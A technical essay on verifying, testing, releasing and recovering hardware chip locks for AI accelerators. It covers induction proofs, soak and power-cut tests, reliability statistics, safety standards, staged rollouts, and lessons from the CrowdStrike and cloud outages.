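Model checking is an automated search for a way to break a property. The tool treats a circuit as a machine with a finite number of states, where a state is one setting of all its registers. In bounded model checking, the simplest version, the tool starts from reset and considers every possible input for a fixed number of steps. It covers inputs that a tester might not think of, but it misses any violation that first occurs after the last step.

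Suppose a lock checks its authorization every millisecond and counts the checks in a signed 32-bit register for the maintenance log. The firmware treats a negative count as a sign of corrupted memory and stops the chip. The count turns negative at check 2^31, 24.9 days after start-up. A search limited to 1,000 steps covers only the first second, so it misses the fault.

ZipCPU (2019), a blog on digital design, describes the same difficulty with a memory controller that spends its first 20,000 steps in reset. One workaround is to shrink the limit for the proof, for example to three steps. This finds many bugs with little computation, but a chip lock also needs a proof at full size. A license for 10^15 cycles doesn't fit in a 32-bit register, and a proof using a model where every license is for ten cycles would miss that bug.

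The other way is induction, which YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs*, part of the manual for an open-source verification tool, explains as two checks:

1. **Base case:** the property holds for the first *k* steps after reset.
2. **Inductive step:** whenever the property holds for *k* steps in a row, starting from any state at all, it also holds at the next step.

If both checks succeed, the property always holds. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, showed how to run these checks with a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula or shows that none exist. The solver treats the count as 32 unknown bits and looks for any setting of them that breaks the step, so it doesn't have to count up to two billion.

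For the check counter, the property is that the count is never negative. It is also the invariant, the statement that each step has to preserve. The base case is easy, since the count starts at zero. For the inductive step, a four-bit version, which wraps from 7 to −8, shows what happens. The table compares the buggy counter with two possible repairs, both of which send the count back to zero once it has reached 5. (Below 4, all three counters just add one.)

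| Count now | Buggy: always adds 1 | Resets at exactly 5 | Resets at 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | **6** | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | **−8** | **−8** | 0 |

On the buggy counter, the step fails at 7 because the count is not yet negative but will be at the next check. The chip really would stop on its eighth check. In the 32-bit version, the solver would report the same failure at 2,147,483,647 without simulating 25 days of operation.

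The counter that resets at exactly 5 also fails the inductive step at 7, although it never reaches 7 in normal use. YosysHQ warns that a failed inductive step doesn't necessarily mean a bug, because the failure may start from a state the chip can't reach. The engineer can solve this by proving a stronger invariant, that the count is always between 0 and 5. The step then succeeds because counts from 0 to 4 go up by one and 5 resets to 0. The stronger invariant also proves that the count is never negative.

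Resetting at 5 *or more* passes with the original invariant. It is also the better design, because the prover's "false" alarm pointed to a real weakness in resetting at exactly 5. If a stray particle flipped one bit and turned 5 (0101) into 7 (0111), a chip that resets at exactly 5 would stop at the next check, while one that resets at 5 or more would return to zero and continue.

An engineer could instead try a larger *k*. With four bits, *k* = 3 is enough, because nothing leads into 6, so the chip can't take three steps in a row on the way to −8. With 32 bits and a reset at exactly one million, *k* would have to exceed two billion. If the counter can also pause, no *k* works, because the tool can construct a path that stays at an unreachable value for any number of steps. Sheeran and colleagues solve that problem by ruling out paths that repeat a state, but they concede that some systems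 will be too deep for the method. Most of the effort therefore goes into finding the right invariant.

The same kind of one-step check exposes the bug in the 50-bit allowance. The engineer checks whether adding a license can ever reduce the allowance, and the solver returns a counterexample with a starting balance above about 1.26 × 10^14 cycles. Proving the unlocking deadline takes more effort, because 10 seconds at 1.98 GHz is almost 20 billion steps. Engineers usually define a measure of the work remaining and prove that it starts below the limit and falls at every step. If the circuit can wait forever for a memory that doesn't respond, the measure stops falling and the proof correctly fails.

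### What the proof takes for granted

A verification tool must prove assertions but accepts assumptions without proof. If an engineer responds to the failed step on the buggy counter by *assuming* that the count stays below 6, the tool reports success, but the chip still stops. YosysHQ cautions that assumptions can hide counterexamples in this way.

Most bad assumptions are less obvious. For example, if the model assumes that the regulator issues license IDs in order, the tool never tries license 255 after license 43, and the recovery property passes on a chip that one clerical error can lock forever. The model has to allow for mistakes by the issuer and for power failure at any moment. YosysHQ recommends leaving the reset signal free to change after the first few steps, so that the tool also looks for bugs that follow a restart in the middle of an operation. By default, the same tool updates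 every register at once, so a circuit that passes data between two clocks needs a different setting.

Proving a whole ECDSA circuit correct together with the license logic is very hard, so engineers will usually have to replace the circuit with a simple model that returns "valid" or "invalid". That model cannot reveal the missing zero byte, but tests with real signatures from the regulator's own software can. About 900 signatures give a 99.9% chance of catching a bug that makes one in 128 fail.

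Assumptions can also contradict each other, and then the tool can prove anything, because no behavior is left to check. A simple safeguard is to ask the tool for an example in which the chip locks, receives a license and unlocks. If the tool can't produce one, the assumptions have excluded normal use.

Even a sound proof covers only the design, not manufacturing defects in a particular chip. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) write in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* that defective processors and accelerators get through manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as the industry's targets allow. If a chip has 10,000 security blocks that must all open, the factory should therefore open every block at least once before sale. A design can also fail as a whole even when each part has passed its proofs. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional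 Verification Study* (2026) lists recovery, firmware and power behavior among the areas whose interactions can make a product fail after every formal property has passed.

### Tests on finished silicon

A 90-day soak test, which runs chips continuously, would have been long enough to reveal the B200's hang at 66 days. But it lasts only 2,160 hours, or 6.6% of the 32,768 hours at which HPE's drives failed. If the tester can set the hour counter to 32,760, the test can reach that limit in eight hours.

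**Preloading counters.** Setting a single counter to a high value may not reproduce the faults of an aged device. The drive fault at 40,000 hours involved a position in a circular buffer, so a drive with a preloaded hour count and an empty buffer might have passed the test. The tester should load all the state an aged device would have, including full logs and many used licenses, and keep it consistent, or replay years of events at high speed. The list of counters has to come from the source code, because testers could otherwise miss some, such as a count of idle hours.

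Preloading also requires write access to the counters, which a smuggler would want too. The manufacturer should permanently disable that access on production chips before sale, and a separate test should confirm that it is disabled. The tests have to run on the exact firmware that will ship, because a mistake in the release build can cause a lockout, as happened when someone left VMware's expiry code enabled in a release.

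The tester should move the chip's clock through every expiry date in its certificates and through 19 January 2038, when a signed 32-bit count of seconds since 1970 overflows. The tester should also check the end of February in every year of the service life, because a faulty clock can insert a leap day in the wrong year. For example, a clock that misreads binary-coded decimal, as described earlier for 2010, handles 2028 correctly because it reads 28 as 40, and both are divisible by four. But it reads 30 as 48, so it inserts a 29 February into 2030. Testing only the next real leap day, in 2028, would miss the fault that makes the fleet fail in 2030.

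These tests require signed messages that give a future time. If one leaked and a production chip accepted it, the chip might reject the correct time for years. The test server therefore needs its own signing key, which no production chip should trust.

One test cuts the power while the chip is writing a license record. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip records a license ID as used and then adds the cycles. If the power fails between those steps, the owner loses that license, which is tolerable, but the chip must not be left with a half-written record it can't read. If a write takes 10 milliseconds, cutting the power at intervals of 10 microseconds gives 1,000 different cuts. Ten repetitions of each, at a minute per restart, would take ten boards about 17 hours. The chip passes if, after every restart, it accepts either the same license or the next one, and never counts a license twice.

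Fuse memory makes this expensive. With 100 spare bits per chip, the 10,000 cuts would use up 100 chips, which would cost $3 million at $30,000 each. Testers could make most of the cuts on a small test chip with the same fuse circuit, at different temperatures and voltages, because a partly blown fuse may read as 0 one day and 1 the next.

A test of restarting a 100,000-chip cluster can use 1,000 real chips and simulate the other 99,000 by sending their requests from ordinary computers. In Petrie's main off-switch design, every block needs its own license, so if each chip has 10,000 blocks, the cluster would need a billion signatures after a power cut. At 20,000 signatures a second, which is fast for secure key-storage hardware, that takes about 14 hours. A license server sized by the number of chips rather than blocks would seem adequate until the first full restart. The test should also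 begin with everything switched off, in case the license server depends on a machine that is waiting for a license.

The tester injects faults by disconnecting the network, stopping the clock, corrupting a license, crashing the checking program and triggering a tamper sensor, then compares each result with the response the designer chose. The ten possible pairs of these faults also need testing, because a storm that cuts the network can easily cut the power to a clock. Chen and colleagues note that engineers can no longer see or control a chip's internal signals once it is in silicon. Testers therefore have to inject faults inside the security blocks before manufacture, in a simulation or an emulator.

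### How much a clean record proves

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate *p* at which *n* trials would all succeed only 5% of the time: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × *p* is about 3. To show that a chip wrongly rejects fewer than one valid license in a million, a tester needs three million trials without a failure. This is practical, since 1,000 chips that each try one license a minute would finish in 50 hours. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and if it leads to a firmware fix, the count for the new version starts from zero.

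Limits on permanent lockouts are much harder to test. Showing that a security block has at most a one in 4.4 million chance of permanent lockout over its lifetime requires about 13 million block lifetimes with no such lockout. At 10,000 blocks per chip, that means running 1,320 chips for their whole service life.

This reasoning holds only if the renewals are independent. Three million renewals in one week, on chips with the same firmware, give no information about a fault that first appears in week 196.

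In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify aircraft software by testing alone. The usual requirement was a failure probability of about one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in roughly 10^10 hours. Observing a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one system on test, or 114 years with 10,000.

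Even a far more modest target for a chip lock could be impractical to verify by testing. Suppose a regulator wants no more than one fleet-wide lockout a century. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 years of operation without a lockout. Running 10,000 chips side by side doesn't shorten the test if the fault depends on the date, because all the chips go through each date at the same time. Butler and Finelli add in a footnote that testing is even harder when the failure rate changes over time, since the tester has to put the system into a state typical of each point in its life and test it there. Preloading does much the same thing at the points where the code suggests trouble.

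Their paper is more encouraging for license checks, because its enormous figures apply to software that handles ten inputs a second. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to a failure in testing drops from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. License renewals are similarly infrequent, so a tester could run many lifetimes' worth of them. They warn that slow systems tend to take longer to process each input, and that someone has to verify each answer. The check that compares a counter with a limit on every clock cycle runs too often to benefit from this shorter testing time.

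Butler and Finelli also looked at whether developers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, it would reach the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. A falling bug count before release is encouraging but very weak evidence that no remaining fault would stop a whole fleet.

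### Are ordinary chip-design methods enough?

Petrie expects ordinary chip-design methods to reduce the risk that flawed security blocks cause false lockouts, but the industry's figures make this less reassuring.

Siemens and the Wilson Research Group regularly survey engineers on how their projects turned out. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of those working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The rest needed at least one respin, a corrected design and another round of manufacturing. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, told Semiconductor Engineering that the historical rate was around 30% (*First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*).

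The older figures are not strictly comparable because the survey changed its recruitment method in 2024. The latest drop is harder to dismiss because Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which had 320 participants on custom-chip projects, reports that recruitment was the same in both years. Logic errors remain a major cause of respins, but timing, power, firmware and security problems also contribute, and Siemens says the data don't point to any single explanation.

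A respin means that somebody caught the problem before mass production, so these figures don't give the share of shipped chips with serious bugs. In that sense, Petrie is right that most circuit blocks in most shipped chips work. But Chen and colleagues report critical bugs that escaped even though the tests had reached "100% coverage", and Verification Academy found that more bugs were escaping into production on projects using FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reprogram.

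The larger problem with Petrie's comparison is that a bug missed before release is harder to fix in a security block than in an ordinary one. When an ordinary block has a bug, the maker can often work around it in a driver, or turn the block off and sell a slightly slower chip. Petrie's security blocks are hardwired so that nobody can turn them off. If a flaw keeps them locked, the chip stops working and must be replaced.

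A security block is tiny and has one narrow job, so it is a much better candidate for a complete proof than almost anything else on the chip. Ordinary verification techniques are probably sufficient for these blocks if they include induction at full register width, but simulation and coverage targets alone are not. A proof of the block does not cover the circuit that carries licenses to it or the service that issues them.

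### What a deadline does to testing

Petrie roughly estimated that a robust version of the firmware lock would take six months. Verification takes about half the time on chip projects, according to a Verification Academy survey, and the same share here would be three months. A 90-day soak test would use all of it, leaving no time to fix any problems it found. The comparison is imperfect because a firmware team can correct mistakes after release. However, that is a weak reason to release early if a mistake could stop the chip from accepting the fix.

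The schedule would probably slip as well. Foster said that about two-thirds of chip projects used to run late and that the share had risen to 75%, and most participants in the 2026 survey were also behind. Lateness could plausibly cause bugs, although the survey doesn't show that it does. Power-cut sweeps, full-cluster restarts and soaks all need nearly finished hardware and firmware, so they come last, and teams cut them when a project runs late. Enforcement testing is less likely to be cut because outside reviewers ask for it.

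Petrie and Aarne also aim to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they give no number for their goal of rare false positives. Without one, nobody can show that the project has missed that goal, although a missed deadline would be obvious. A developer who expects schedule pressure should set the numerical limits and the list of tests before setting the release date, and record who may waive a test. There is less reason to rush a lock built into the silicon, since Petrie and Aarne expect that adding hardware changes to all the leading accelerators will take one to four years.

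### What the existing standards leave out

Two families of standards come close to what a chip lock needs, but both treat stopping as the safe outcome, so a regulator may not be able to rely on an established certificate.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, which means that systems protecting people from machinery work correctly. ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. Both standards set failure-rate targets for hardware that wears out. To prevent design errors, they prescribe how to specify, review and test a system, and they recommend formal methods for the more demanding safety levels. A lock's developer could adopt much of this directly.

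IEC 61508 classifies a failure as safe if it makes a protective system shut down a machine needlessly. The standard's safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. Suppose that in a billion hours a system has 10 undetected dangerous failures, 30 detected ones and 60 needless shutdowns. Its safe failure fraction is 90%. If the needless shutdowns rise to 960, the fraction improves to 99%. A chip lock assessed this way would score higher if it had more false lockouts.

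The developer can avoid this by declaring the loss of authorized computing a separate hazard with its own target. IEC 61511, the version for chemical plants and similar sites, offers a useful precedent: it requires the specification to state the highest acceptable rate of needless shutdowns.

FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, covers approved algorithms, key storage, physical protection and self-tests. A module that fails a self-test must stop all cryptographic work. This helps enforcement, but the standard doesn't limit how often a healthy module may fail its self-test. The maker must document how to clear an error and resume normal operation, and recovery must be possible unless the error requires maintenance, service or repair. But a chip that refuses every license after a mistaken license 255 may not have detected any error, so this requirement might not cover it.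 A FIPS 140-3 certificate applies only to particular versions, so a firmware fix for a false lockout may have to wait for a new validation or run without one.

Neither certificate would show that a lock has the aging property or that an owner can restore service from every state the chip can reach.

### AI-assisted verification in 2026

AI is already common in functional verification. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey used AI beyond trials, though only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. The leading uses were finding the causes of failures, generating tests and analyzing coverage. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so the 82.8% does not measure how many teams use language models.

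Hasan and colleagues describe tools that write assertions from a circuit's code and revise them when the verification tool rejects them. In their NVDLA study, a team of AI agents identified what needed protection, worked out the threat, and wrote the test plan and test code. Chen and colleagues report that participants in a December 2024 workshop judged AI methods to be in their infancy for finding obscure bugs that only a particular sequence of inputs reveals, but that judgment is too old to be strong evidence about current models.

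For a chip lock, AI may be most useful for finding invariants, which is the slow part of a proof by induction. A mistake there does little harm, because the prover rejects a false invariant. If a model suggests a false assumption, though, the prover accepts it, and the developer gets a worthless proof that looks exactly like a good one. People outside the development team should therefore read every assumption and property line by line, but they can largely leave the invariants to the machine. AI can also write power-cut and fault tests much faster than a person, but it doesn't shorten a 90-day soak test or the wait for new silicon.

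### Acceptance checklist

A lock is ready for release when its developer can show evidence for each of these points:

1. The specification gives numbers for the service life, the unlocking deadline, the acceptable rates of temporary and permanent false lockouts, and the most chips that any single fault may stop.
2. The developer has proved all five properties for the license logic at full register width, and has listed every part of the system that the proofs leave out.
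3. Independent reviewers have approved each assumption, and the tool has produced an example of a chip locking and unlocking normally.
4. The recovery proof allows for mistaken licenses, lost licenses and a restart at any moment.
5. At least 900 licenses from the issuer's production software, delivered by the route that owners will use, have all unlocked their chips.
6. Every counter in the source code has passed its limit on a chip with the release firmware and a realistic old state, or the developer has proved that it can't get there within the service life.
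7. The chip has run through every end of February, every certificate expiry and every known clock overflow in its service life.
8. After 10,000 power cuts during license writes, every chip accepted the same license or the next one.
9. A full cluster, partly simulated if necessary, has restarted from a complete power loss within the time the specification allows.
10. Every fault in the response table, alone and in pairs, has led to the chosen response.
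11. The current firmware version has completed three million renewals without a false rejection, if the limit is one in a million.
12. Chips from the production line refuse the test keys and the commands that load counters.
13. Every failure seen in testing has an explanation, and nobody has dismissed one as unreachable without a proof.

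## Releasing the feature and recovering from a false lockout

A lock can pass every item on the acceptance checklist and still contain a fault that nobody thought to test for. Releasing the lock carefully limits how many chips the fault can stop before somebody notices, and preparing a recovery in advance limits how long they stay stopped. The best evidence on both practices comes from ordinary software.

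### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a small data file of new attack patterns, and the machines that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran critical services.

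CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of pattern that had 21 fields, when Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and the first four releases, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. One of the July patterns required a specific value in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, past the end of its list, and because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed.

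According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could keep some machines one or two versions behind. But it treated pattern files as data and skipped the stages for them, so staying a version behind gave no protection. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the roughly 8.5 million machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed, probably soon enough for the company to cancel the rest of the release.

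Other companies have made the same mistake. In 2025, Google released a new quota check in stages, but not the policy data that later crashed it. Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the code had no feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025. *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company's new software had to pass several gates, while configuration changes reached hundreds of cities almost instantly.

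For a chip lock, this kind of data includes rule updates, location cut-offs and license formats. If a license field has always been blank, the first license with a value in that field may trigger code that has never run on a customer's chip. Anything that can change a chip's decision should therefore go out in stages.

A regulator should rarely need to change every chip on the same day, because it can decline to renew the licenses of an owner it suspects. It may still want to close a hole at once, as Cloudflare did in December when it responded to a newly found vulnerability.

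### Releasing the lock in five steps

1. Run the check in report-only mode. The chip records when it would have stopped, but keeps working. A month of hourly checks on 100,000 chips gives 72 million results. This catches misread IDs, slow networks and issuer errors. It misses faults in stopping and unlocking, because nothing locks. Somebody has to investigate each would-be lockout, since some will be correct, and the chip should keep its trial records in ordinary memory to save fuse bits.
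2. Turn on stopping for a small group, say 100 chips whose owners have agreed. The group should include every chip model and type of site, and each chip should run out of allowance, lock and recover at least once. This catches a lock that won't reopen. It will probably miss a fault that affects one chip in 1,000, which has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 chips.
3. Widen in stages, for example to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips, with a written condition for halting. This catches rarer faults and an overloaded license service. It misses anything that takes longer than a stage to appear, so each stage should include at least two renewals and a restart.
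4. Stagger the licenses' expiry dates and the counters' starting values. The first chips to reach a limit then warn the owners of the rest. This doesn't help with a calendar fault, because every chip reaches 29 February on the same day.
5. Keep part of the fleet on the previous version, in whole clusters so that a training job doesn't mix the two. This keeps some chips running if the new version is faulty. It doesn't help with a fault that both versions share, and attackers can study the new version's fixes to find holes in the old one.

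The halt condition should have numerical thresholds. A reasonable rule would halt the release after any permanent lockout, after a second unexplained temporary lockout in the same stage, or when more than 1% of a stage's chips stop reporting for ten minutes. The rule has to count missing reports because a crashed chip may be unable to report anything. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from US and Australian security agencies, suggests an automatic breaker that halts a release in an emergency.

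None of these stages would have caught HPE's 32,768-hour fault before the release was complete. Suppose a release takes 12 weeks from the first chip to the last. If the counter started when the maker turned on the lock, the first 100 chips would fail 3.7 years later, and the last chips to receive it would have 12 weeks left. That warning is useful only if somebody is still watching the first 100 chips. If the counter started at the factory, the oldest chips would fail first, whichever stage they were in.

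The maker can get a longer warning of false lockouts by running a few dozen of its own chips with every clock and counter set a year ahead, using test keys that no customer's chip accepts. Those chips should reach most leap days, certificate expiries and counter limits a year before customers' chips do.

A report-only period would also help with a dispute in the United States over the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Representative Bill Foster's account that NVIDIA's representatives told him the company could implement them. Foster is a cosponsor of the act. Even if NVIDIA can implement tracking, the feature would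 still need testing, and a report-only period would test it without stopping any chips.

### Recognizing a false lockout

When chips stop, the quickest way to find the cause is to compare them with the chips that are still running.

| What the stopped chips share | Likely cause | How to prevent more lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Time since power-on | A counter limit | Reset the other chips in small groups before they reach it |
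| The moment they stopped, at every site | A date, an expired certificate or a bad update | Withdraw the update and leave working chips switched on |
| Firmware version, but not the moment | A fault in the license logic | Halt that version's release |
| A batch of licenses | An issuer error | Replace the unused licenses from that batch |
| One site | A network fault or a wrong location cut-off | Deliver licenses by another route, or correct the cut-off |
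| Nothing obvious | Worn parts, or correct lockouts | Investigate each chip |

Finding the cause requires comparing the stopped chips with working ones. If 90% of the stopped chips run version 12, that isn't evidence against version 12 when 90% of the fleet runs it. But if the stopped chips all stopped between 1,580 and 1,590 hours after power-on, and the rest of the fleet ranges from zero to 4,000 hours, the cause is almost certainly a counter.

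Knowing the general type of fault may not be enough to choose the repair. HPE gave customers scripts to find the drives at risk, but the 32,768-hour fault and the 40,000-hour fault each needed its own script and its own firmware.

Some reports of false lockouts will come from owners whose licenses the regulator deliberately refused to renew. The regulator's records should show whether it meant to refuse, which is another reason to log every refusal and the grounds for it.

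### Stopping the damage and restoring service

The maker should freeze all updates as soon as a false lockout looks likely. If renewal still works, the authority should also renew the remaining chips early. Operators should not restart a working chip to see whether that helps, because a restart erases its current allowance. Where a counter makes resets necessary, as on the 787 and the B200, the replacement licenses must be ready before the reset.

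The license service could limit the damage by automatically pausing when it is about to refuse more than 1% of renewals in an hour. A person could then decide whether to proceed while the chips use up their remaining allowance. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, planned a similar safeguard after an outage in October 2025, when unreliable health checks took working servers out of service. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a "velocity control" that will cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed checks.

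The operator should next copy the logs, counters, clock readings and refused licenses from a sample of stopped chips, because the repair may erase this evidence. It should also leave perhaps ten of those chips locked until the maker has reproduced the fault. At $2 per chip-hour, ten idle chips cost $20 an hour. Under a treaty, the other side's inspectors should get copies too, since they may have to convince their government that the lockout was an accident.

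The operator can then try the repair on a few chips and extend it to more in stages. A hurried repair is also an update, and it can have faults of its own.

### Keeping the repair path open

CrowdStrike corrected its file in 78 minutes, but recovery took about ten days. Falcon's driver loads early in start-up, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file. The company first advised customers to restart on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to repair the machine by hand, which could also require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 24 July, the number of its Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the level in the week before the update. By 29 July it was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation.

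Cloudflare's repair path failed differently. Its security systems blocked staff from the tools they needed, and some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare bot check that was also down. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practiced using it in April 2026.

A chip lock should therefore stop only the computing units. The small processor that receives licenses, installs firmware and reports errors has to keep working on a locked chip, even without a valid license or a correct date. Petrie's embedded off-switch might not meet this requirement, because some of its security blocks may control data routing. If a license had to pass through a route controlled by a shut block, it could never reach the block it was meant to open.

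Protection against older firmware can also stop the maker from reversing a bad update. Petrie's firmware design stores the lowest permitted version number in a ratchet, a counter that only goes up. If version 12 locks out honest owners and the ratchet is at 12, the chip won't install version 11, even if version 11 worked correctly. The maker can sign the old code again as version 13, if a locked chip can still install it.

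Raising the ratchet only after a version has finished its staged release would be safer. The delay adds little risk if version 11 also checks licenses and has no known holes. The lock's first release is harder, because rolling it back would remove the lock completely. Petrie wants owners to raise the ratchet as soon as they install that release. The maker should therefore have a second, simpler version with a working lock ready before the release begins.

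### Three ways to release a locked fleet

| | Emergency licenses issued in advance | Release key split among several parties | Physical service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful when | The network or the license service is down | The usual issuer has lost its key or refuses to sign | The chip can't read any license |
| Likely speed for a fleet | Minutes | Hours | Weeks |
| Main weakness | Doesn't work if each license has to answer a fresh random number | Too few key holders may be available | Needs a technician for every chip |
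| Misuse | An owner keeps computing after losing authorization | Key holders collude, or withhold signatures to win concessions | A smuggler steals the service tool or bribes a technician |

Petrie suggests that, to prevent stockpiling, regulators could require proof that an owner has used its old licenses before issuing more. This conflicts with keeping an emergency license, which has to stay unused until it is needed. Having a trustee hold one seven-day license per chip, and release it only in an emergency, would limit misuse to a week.

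For split keys, Petrie mentions requiring signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators. Securosys' *Primus HSM CyberVault (X2 models)* (2025) lists a similar control for administrators of commercial key-storage hardware, which requires some number of security officers from a larger group to act together. As with treaty updates, requiring any three of five signatures makes a deadlock much less likely than requiring all five. The key should sign only short licenses for named chips, and the holders should publish each license.

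Physical service is a poor plan for a whole fleet. At 15 minutes per chip, 100,000 chips need 25,000 hours of work, or about a month of eight-hour days for 100 technicians. Physical service also attracts fraud. Within days of the CrowdStrike outage, criminals were distributing a fake recovery manual and a fake Falcon update that installed malicious software. A service tool should only be able to load firmware that the maker has signed, so that someone who steals the tool can't use it to unlock a chip.

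### When a power cut resets 100,000 chips

On 20 October 2026, a disruption to the external power supply made workloads unavailable in one zone of Google Cloud's London region (Google Cloud, 2026). Suppose a similar outage cuts power to 100,000 chips that use Petrie's main off-switch design, each with 1,000 security blocks, the number Petrie uses to estimate a fleet's license needs. When power returns, every block needs a new license, so the authorizer has to sign 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million licenses.

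The authorizer would sign them on a hardware security module like those banks use. Entrust publishes signing rates for its nShield 5s modules, and Securosys for its own. The table compares ECDSA, which Petrie's main design uses, with ML-DSA-44, a newer scheme that should resist quantum computers.

| One module | Signatures per second | One signature per block | One signature per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
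| Entrust base model, 256-bit ECDSA | 2,085 | 13.3 hours | 48 seconds |
| Entrust top model, 256-bit ECDSA | 21,826 | 76 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Securosys top model, 256-bit ECDSA | 45,000 | 37 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Entrust top model, ML-DSA-44 | 2,780 | 10 hours | 36 seconds |

Thales advertises more than 20,000 operations per second for a comparable module, so Entrust's top figure is not unusual. If all the chips belong to one training run, a 76-minute wait wastes about 127,000 chip-hours, or $255,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Ten modules would cut the wait to under eight minutes, but the authorizer would have to protect the key in ten devices.

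The order of signing also affects how soon chips return to work. If the module finishes one chip before starting the next, half the chips are working after 38 minutes. If it signs for blocks in random order, hardly any chip has all 1,000 of its licenses until the last few seconds.

Timeouts could make the delay endless. Suppose each chip's blocks discard their numbers after 30 minutes and generate new ones, and the top Entrust model handles requests in order of arrival. It unlocks about 39,000 chips in the first half hour. The other 61,000 chips then send new requests, but the module spends the next 46 minutes signing numbers that the blocks have already discarded. By the time it reaches the new requests, the blocks have discarded those numbers too, and no more chips unlock until somebody intervenes.

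AWS had a similar collapse in its October 2025 outage. A management system held a short lease on each physical server, and many leases lapsed while a database was down. When the database recovered, the system tried to renew them all, but the renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system to clear the queues, and the last leases were restored three hours after the database recovered. The outage is another reason for each block to keep its number until a valid license arrives.

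One signature per chip is a better solution than faster hardware. The chip can combine its blocks' numbers in a Merkle tree. It hashes the numbers in pairs (a hash is a short fingerprint of data), then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains after ten rounds. The authorizer signs that value. Each block receives the signature and the ten hashes it needs to confirm that its number went into the signed value. The blocks still check their authorization independently, so an attacker still has to defeat most of them. The drawback is that each block needs a hashing circuit.

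Using one signature per chip would also reduce the damage from some bugs. If the issuer's software corrupts one signature in 128, a chip that needs 1,000 signatures will almost certainly receive at least one bad one, so practically the whole fleet stays locked. If each chip needs only one signature, about 780 chips stay locked, or one in 128.

Smugglers could also exploit mass restarts. Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip, so the authorizer can't tell from a random number which chip generated it. An owner could falsely report a power cut and submit numbers from chips in another country. The authorizer could issue one-day licenses at first and check with the electricity supplier before issuing longer ones.

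### Telling people and paying for the loss

A stopped chip should alert its operator at once, and the operator should tell the maker and the regulator within an hour. The maker then has to warn everyone whose chips share the suspected version, age or license batch. HPE learned of the 40,000-hour fault from its supplier in February 2020 and told customers the next month, which was soon enough because most drives had months left. For a fault that occurs after 66 days of uptime, a month's delay could take up nearly half of that time.

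During an incident, Cloudflare now posts updates at fixed intervals, such as every 30 or 60 minutes, even if nothing has changed. CISA, FBI and ACSC advise makers to check customers' contact details in advance. CrowdStrike published a preliminary review five days after its faulty update and the full analysis after 18 days. Those would be reasonable deadlines for a chip maker too. The maker can withhold details that would help an attacker until most chips are repaired, but owners need to know the symptoms and the remedy immediately.

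US proposals cover this kind of incident less fully. A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, in a text from the House Rules Committee, would require exporters to report promptly to the Commerce Department if they have credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been tampered with. The reporting duty does not mention authorized chips that a security mechanism has stopped. If a regulator requires a lock, it should also require reports of these false lockouts, or it will have no way to calculate the false-rejection rate.

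Ordinary software contracts leave much of the loss with the customer. After the outage, CrowdStrike answered customers' questions about its finances by citing its $4.0 billion in cash, its insurance and the limits on liability in its standard terms. Such limits are harder to defend for a lock that the law requires, because the owner can't refuse the product or choose another supplier. Suing the regulator may not help, since US law generally bars damages claims over a federal agency's discretionary decisions.

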